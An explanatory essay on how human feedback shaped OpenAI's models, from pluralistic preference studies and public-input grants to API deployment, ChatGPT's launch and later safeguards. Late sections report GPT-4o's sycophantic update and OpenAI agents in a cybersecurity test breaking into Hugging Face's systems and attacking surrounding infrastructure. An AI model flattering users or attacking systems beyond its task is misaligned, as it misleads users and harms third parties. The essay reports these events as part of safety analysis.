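Polls show what people think about guns or abortion, but not which reply they want from a chatbot. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked about both. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, profiled each one, and had them talk to 21 models about subjects they chose. Participants saw up to four replies to their opening message and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Unlike InstructGPT's labelers, they judged answers to their own prompts and were not told what a good answer was.

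Respondents mostly agreed that a model should be factual, fluent and helpful, with average importance ratings of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether it should reflect their values; that item averaged 54, with ratings spread widely on both sides. A fairer process would offer people a model tailored to their values, but many may not want one. The sample was much broader than OpenAI's 40 labelers, but everyone in it spoke English, and it still leaned white, Western and educated.

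A larger study, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), examined whether models' answers cover the range that people prefer. The team, mostly from Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and found a problem that recruiting more people doesn't solve.

Participants chose among replies to everyday requests. The researchers had selected some of these replies to express opposite values: secular or traditional, and individual self-expression or economic and physical security. On the secular-traditional scale, a person who always chose the secular reply scored 1, one who always chose the traditional reply scored 0, and balanced replies counted as 0.5. The average person scored near the middle, but every country had many people who leaned toward each of the four combinations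 of these values.

The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests in English, and nearly all the answers were on the secular, self-expressive side. Only 41% of people's scores were at or above the models' lowest scores on both scales. (A language model classified the answers, with 80–91% accuracy on examples whose values the researchers already knew.)

This matters for RLHF because labelers can only choose among the replies a model generates. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, and all four replies are secular, a religious labeler cannot show a preference for comfort drawn from faith. On average, only 15% of sets of four ordinary replies included a traditional one. When the researchers asked a model to write four replies representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%.

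Zhang and colleagues also found that four common ways of adapting a model all worked better on the deliberately varied replies, even when a single model wrote them all, than on the replies from PRISM's 21 models. InstructGPT's labelers mostly ranked answers from supervised models. Nobody measured how varied those answers were, but a more diverse team ranking the same answers might have changed little.

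Several projects in 2026 built something close to the group-specific models that the InstructGPT paper proposed:

- For *PALMs* (2026), researchers trained a separate model for each of the five countries in the Meta study, using between about 92,000 and 193,000 preference pairs per country.
- The researchers behind *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) used PRISM ratings to train reward models for particular countries, then checked the scores against each country's answers to opinion surveys.
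- For *PLURAL* (2026), researchers turned answers to an international values survey into about 500,000 artificial preference examples representing 20 countries. Training on them cut the error in matching a country's values by up to 27.7% compared with strong alternatives.

The *PLURAL* team also ran a blind test with 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan, who judged the adapted model's answers more representative of their national values. This is better evidence than a survey score, though it covers only three countries. The Meta team found wide disagreement within all five countries it studied, so a model adapted to the typical Indian or Brazilian could still fail to reflect minority views, just as a global model does.

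### OpenAI's attempts to ask the public

In May 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in letting the public decide how AI should behave. Agarwal is sixth of the seven authors on the announcement, *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023). Another is Shibani Santurkar, who had led the comparison of models with polls. They asked, among other things, whether a model should by default reflect a median person in the world, in the user's country or in the user's demographic group. Each team had to involve at least 500 people and publish its results, but the company said the experiments were not meant to bind its decisions, "at least for now".

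That June, OpenAI also agreed to consider and respond to a separate exercise by the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit. According to CIP's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted statements about what would make AI safe for the public.

Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries sought the ten grants. One winning team, which described its work in *OpenAI x DFT*, asked 500 Americans how a chatbot should respond in divisive situations such as a request for advice about abortion. The team arranged their answers in a "moral graph" showing which values they considered wisest.

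Tyna Eloundou and Teddy Lee reported the results in OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024), which does not name Agarwal. Many teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI, and most teams struggled to reach people with poor internet access.

The most encouraging result came from a team called Collective Dialogues, which looked for rules that opposing groups could both accept. Every guideline it produced with American participants, including one on vaccine information, had over 72% support among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. But a few people in each session objected to any restriction on which questions an assistant could answer, and majority voting overrode them.

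OpenAI then formed a Collective Alignment team to build public input into its models. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which has Agarwal as one of four core contributors, surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants ranked four replies to each of 5 to 20 prompts on contested subjects and explained their choices. A language model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

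People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because some of the agreement may come from the ranking model's training on human preference data rather than from the written rules.

Researchers and a reasoning model used the disagreements to propose changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reported that the company was updating its guidelines on political content. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants to confirm that it had understood their views.

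Agarwal is also listed last among the five authors on a follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). *CoVal* used the same participants' own criteria for a good answer as well as their rankings. The team published a full set of criteria, including contradictory ones, and a short version with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for most prompts.

The short version omits some views that appear in the full set. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the full set includes one request to leave out religious commentary unless the user asks for it and another to explain the relevant Islamic context. The short version includes neither request and calls for a neutral tone, cited facts, some mention of gender equality and simple analogies.

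In a test on new answers, both versions predicted an individual's choice between two answers a little over 60% of the time and matched the crowd's combined ranking on about 75% of pairs. Because a crowd is easier to predict than its members, a developer who looked only at the combined figure would overestimate how well the criteria served each person. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that when people are split, any single score builds in a particular compromise.

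### Whether broader representation would help

Consulting more people is worthwhile even if they disagree. Forty contractors, chosen partly for thinking like the researchers, helped shape answers for many people who had no say. A wider group can object to things a narrow one would never notice, and those objections are useful even if the developer overrules them. Having several people judge each comparison would at least have shown OpenAI where its labelers disagreed.

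Ouyang and colleagues reply that no process, however participatory, can produce a model that matches everyone's preferences or makes tradeoffs everyone would endorse. After its 2025 survey, OpenAI likewise concluded that on some questions "no single default will satisfy everyone". This is clearly right, but it is not a reason to avoid asking people what they prefer. The vaccine guideline did not satisfy everyone, but most people in groups that usually disagree still found it acceptable.

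Separate models for separate groups would avoid some of these compromises, but only where the answer mainly concerns the person asking. If one group's model writes insults about another group, having their own model does not help the people insulted. Someone must still set limits that apply to every model. In its projects so far, OpenAI has taken advice from the public on those limits but made the decisions itself.

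## What release to users showed, and the paper's place in OpenAI's deployment policy

OpenAI began asking the public how its models should behave only after millions of people were using them. Until then, it relied mainly on what people typed into its products to learn what they wanted, and it treated studying this input as safety research as well as business.

### Which models customers received

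In January 2021, OpenAI gave some API customers an early InstructGPT model that it had trained only on labelers' demonstrations. On January 27, 2022, it made newer InstructGPT models the API's default. This was the first time OpenAI had applied its alignment research to a product.

OpenAI did not explain the "slightly different" method behind these newer models for most of 2022. It then described the method in an index of models for researchers, which is no longer on the company's site but is still available in Chinese translation on cfanz.cn. In this method, called FeedME ("feedback made easy"), labelers scored models' answers for overall quality, and OpenAI trained the next model to imitate those that got 7 out of 7, along with human-written demonstrations. Unlike PPO, FeedME therefore trains a model only on good answers and does not teach it which of its own answers to avoid.

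| API model | Starting point | Human-feedback training |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only |
| text-davinci-001 | GPT-3 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-002 | GPT-3.5 | FeedME |
| text-davinci-003 | GPT-3.5 | Reward model and PPO |

The last of these came out on November 28, 2022, according to Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*. In the index, OpenAI matched the paper's 175B supervised model to davinci-instruct-beta but listed no close match for the final InstructGPT models at any size.

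So the evidence that reinforcement learning worked is the controlled test that Ouyang and colleagues reported, not customers' satisfaction during most of 2022. In that test, labelers preferred InstructGPT to the 175B supervised model about 73% of the time.

Many people mixed the models up. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a LessWrong writer admitted spending months telling dozens of people about odd behavior in text-davinci-002 "due to RLHF", without anyone objecting. The mistake may have been smaller than it looked, because Jan Leike said in a discussion thread that the top-rated answers came from a mix of previously trained models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have picked up their habits by imitating those answers.

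The index also complicates Santurkar and colleagues' comparison of models with opinion polls. The two models they compared, davinci and text-davinci-003, differ in their starting model as well as in their feedback training. GPT-3.5, a name OpenAI first used publicly in the index, was trained on code as well as text. Some of the shift in opinions could have come from the new starting model.

### The argument for controlled access

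In their discussion of broader impacts, Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a model that follows instructions better is also more useful to people with bad intentions, such as those who want to produce misinformation or abusive text. InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be offensive. They call alignment techniques one tool among several and list areas where developers should use language models with great care or not at all, including medical diagnosis, decisions about credit or housing, political advertising and law enforcement.

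The InstructGPT paper compares three ways of giving people access to a language model. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to run, it is hard to limit harmful uses without regulation. Keeping the model within a few wealthy organizations shuts most people out. A company that keeps its model behind an API can allow only certain applications, watch for misuse, cut off abusers and cap how much text an account generates, which makes it harder to mass-produce misinformation.

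This arrangement reduces transparency and concentrates power, because the company sets all of these limits. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge both drawbacks but don't propose a remedy. OpenAI was already selling API access, so it also had a commercial reason to favor the arrangement. The confusion over FeedME is a small example of the lost transparency. Researchers could query the default model as often as they liked but could not find out how OpenAI had trained it.

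The researchers' other policy argument is that more alignment work was a better investment than larger models, at least for tasks like their customers'. Training the 175B supervised model took only about 0.1% of the computing that GPT-3 had needed, and training the PPO-ptx model took about 1.6%, yet labelers preferred even the 1.3B InstructGPT to the 175B GPT-3.

InstructGPT was cheap to train because OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-3, and the small InstructGPT was still less capable than GPT-3. The compute figures also leave out labelers' pay and experimental runs, though the researchers say the total was a fraction of GPT-3's cost. Their point about incentives is stronger. A company can easily refuse a safety method that doubles its costs or ruins its product, and InstructGPT's training method did not do either.

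They also defend working on current models rather than hypothetical future ones. Working with real customers shows researchers which techniques fail, but it does not expose them to problems that arise only when a system is more capable than the people supervising it.

### What OpenAI saw in the API

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), published the day before the InstructGPT paper, describes two years of running the API. Miles Brundage is listed first among its eight authors and Agarwal fourth. Leike and Pamela Mishkin, who also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, are among the others.

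OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which a government or political group floods the internet with misleading articles. It found and stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including promoting dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

As a safeguard, OpenAI limited the length of the model's outputs because earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the limits had little effect on policy violations. Brundage, Agarwal and their co-authors came to think that short posts boosting misleading content might be the greater danger. They probably could not have learned this from a laboratory benchmark.

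OpenAI was unhappy with the existing benchmarks. Some covered only one narrow problem, such as gender bias in occupations, while others grouped every kind of harm under "toxicity". Many used multiple-choice questions or prompts unlike those of real customers. OpenAI was building its own tests and classifiers in response, but its internal studies of the API's wider social effects had "often raised more questions than answers".

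They also admitted some mistakes. OpenAI at first treated GPT-3 as an internal research project and filtered its training data for toxic text less aggressively than it might have. It was also slow to act on some kinds of misuse for which it had no clear policy.

They report, without giving figures, that developers "overwhelmingly prefer" InstructGPT to GPT-3, and they take this as a sign that safety and commercial value can go together. Customers' choices are useful evidence about convenience, since an instruction is easier to write than a set of worked examples, but a customer can prefer a model without noticing its false statements. The authors also caution that what benefits a user may harm others. For example, fully automated copywriting could help the people who publish it and make the internet worse for everyone else.

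### ChatGPT

OpenAI first released both GPT-3 and InstructGPT to small groups of users. It released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, but expected so little of it that it thought the effect would be similar to that of a small release. Staff saw it as a "research preview", Agarwal said in Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023). The underlying technology was about two years old, and the main aim was to fix some of its flaws using public feedback.

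ChatGPT's launch was so quiet that many employees, including some who worked on safety, did not notice it, according to a report quoted by Willison (2023). Colleagues who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but a million people had used it within five days.

Nobody at OpenAI had predicted the demand for ChatGPT to within a factor of ten. This matters for OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment, which is to release systems in stages and learn from each one. The early stages are supposed to be small enough that mistakes do limited damage. ChatGPT's model was not much more capable than those already on the API, but anyone could now use it by typing into a chat window, so OpenAI could not have predicted the demand from tests of the model alone.

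### What observing use can prove

A single case is enough to prove that people will try to use a model in a certain way. Proving that something is rare is much harder. Suppose a serious incident occurs in a share *p* of conversations and the company detects a fraction *d* of incidents. If it has detected none in *n* independent conversations, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above roughly

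$$p = \frac{3}{n\,d}$$

A million conversations without a detected incident therefore rule out incident rates above 3 in a million if monitoring catches everything, but only above 30 in a million if it catches one incident in ten. The company usually doesn't know what share of incidents its monitoring catches. Spam is fairly easy to spot, but plausible bad medical advice may never be noticed. The calculation also assumes that future use will resemble past use, which is doubtful when the next model can do things the last one couldn't.

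The count of hundreds of blocked users has the same problem. Without knowing how many others escaped detection, a reader can't tell whether it reflects good monitoring or widespread abuse. Observation alone also can't show whether InstructGPT reduced misuse, because OpenAI was changing its models, customers and monitoring at the same time.

### When users' approval misled the training

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing the update within days because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. The company said in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

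The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial had seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior was slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific release test for sycophancy, and it released the update based on the favorable results.

This closely resembles the danger Shapira and colleagues conjectured, that sycophancy gets worse when people rate answers to their own prompts. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the episode isn't a clean test of the conjecture. Public use exposed the fault quickly, as iterative deployment is meant to do, but OpenAI had released the update partly because a smaller group of users approved of it.

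### The dispute over cautious release

A month before that update, OpenAI and Brundage, who had left the company in 2024, disagreed publicly about how the company had come to iterative deployment. In a statement on safety and alignment, OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, so it had treated GPT-2, its 2019 language model, with caution out of proportion to the model's apparent power. It now expected steady progress, and so believed the way to make the next system safe was to learn from the current one.

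Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied that this rewrote history. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages and shared what it learned at each one, which is iterative deployment. He accepted that releasing the whole model at once would probably have been fine, but said the caution was not excessive because this was not clear at the time. He worried more that if a company regards past caution as a mistake, the burden of proof could fall on people who want to delay a release, who would have to show that danger is imminent before anyone listens.

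Brundage's historical argument is the stronger one. The March 2022 post describes small initial releases as a normal part of OpenAI's approach, and the limits on output length show that a company can start cautiously, gather evidence and then relax its restrictions. People do learn from using real systems, as OpenAI's statement says, but the value of that learning depends on the first mistakes being tolerable, and a smooth trend in capabilities does not guarantee that they will be.

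Agarwal later turned to systems that act on their own, writing *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* with Brundage and others. The paper, which OpenAI published in December 2023, recommends that developers and users require human approval for some actions, monitor agents automatically and keep the ability to shut them down, measures that don't depend on the model having learned the right preferences.

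### Human feedback among other safeguards

OpenAI now combines human feedback and the Model Spec with other controls. One is the Preparedness Framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds at which the company must add protections, even if a model seems well behaved.

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the highest threshold, Critical, for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. The company released Astra two days later, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

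Several of the protections resemble ones in the InstructGPT paper. OpenAI at first restricted the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. It monitors for misuse and applies stricter limits to accounts it considers risky. The biggest change is that the model now refuses far more requests. Ouyang and colleagues had left refusals to future work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

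That is a big improvement, but if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, a person who made five would succeed at least once 36% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from failure and repeated attempts can get them detected. Still, the figure shows why OpenAI does not rely on refusals alone.

The 2022 argument for an API was mostly about what customers might do, so it gave little help with models that cause harm before release. This happened in 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterward and tightened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It also used the hardest tasks from the cybersecurity test to build a new test, with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding infrastructure instead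 of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

OpenAI wrote this test after a known failure, so Astra's result is good evidence about that failure and weaker evidence about others. The company seems to agree, since it calls alignment training "one layer of safety". Separate classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop a task automatically. They sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

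OpenAI had chosen nearly all of these tests itself, though outsiders had examined its models before. In OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company reported that Apollo Research had tested o1 for scheming and METR had tested the model's ability to work autonomously. In November 2026, OpenAI went further and agreed to let staff from four organizations work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce.

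Transluce's task is the closest to the questions the InstructGPT paper raised. Transluce said in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff would spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. They want to know how well those tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the intended task). An outsider can't easily find that out by only querying the finished model.

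Critics objected mainly to the terms of access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors and welcomed the voluntary pilot, but agreed that it did not meet Altman's promise.
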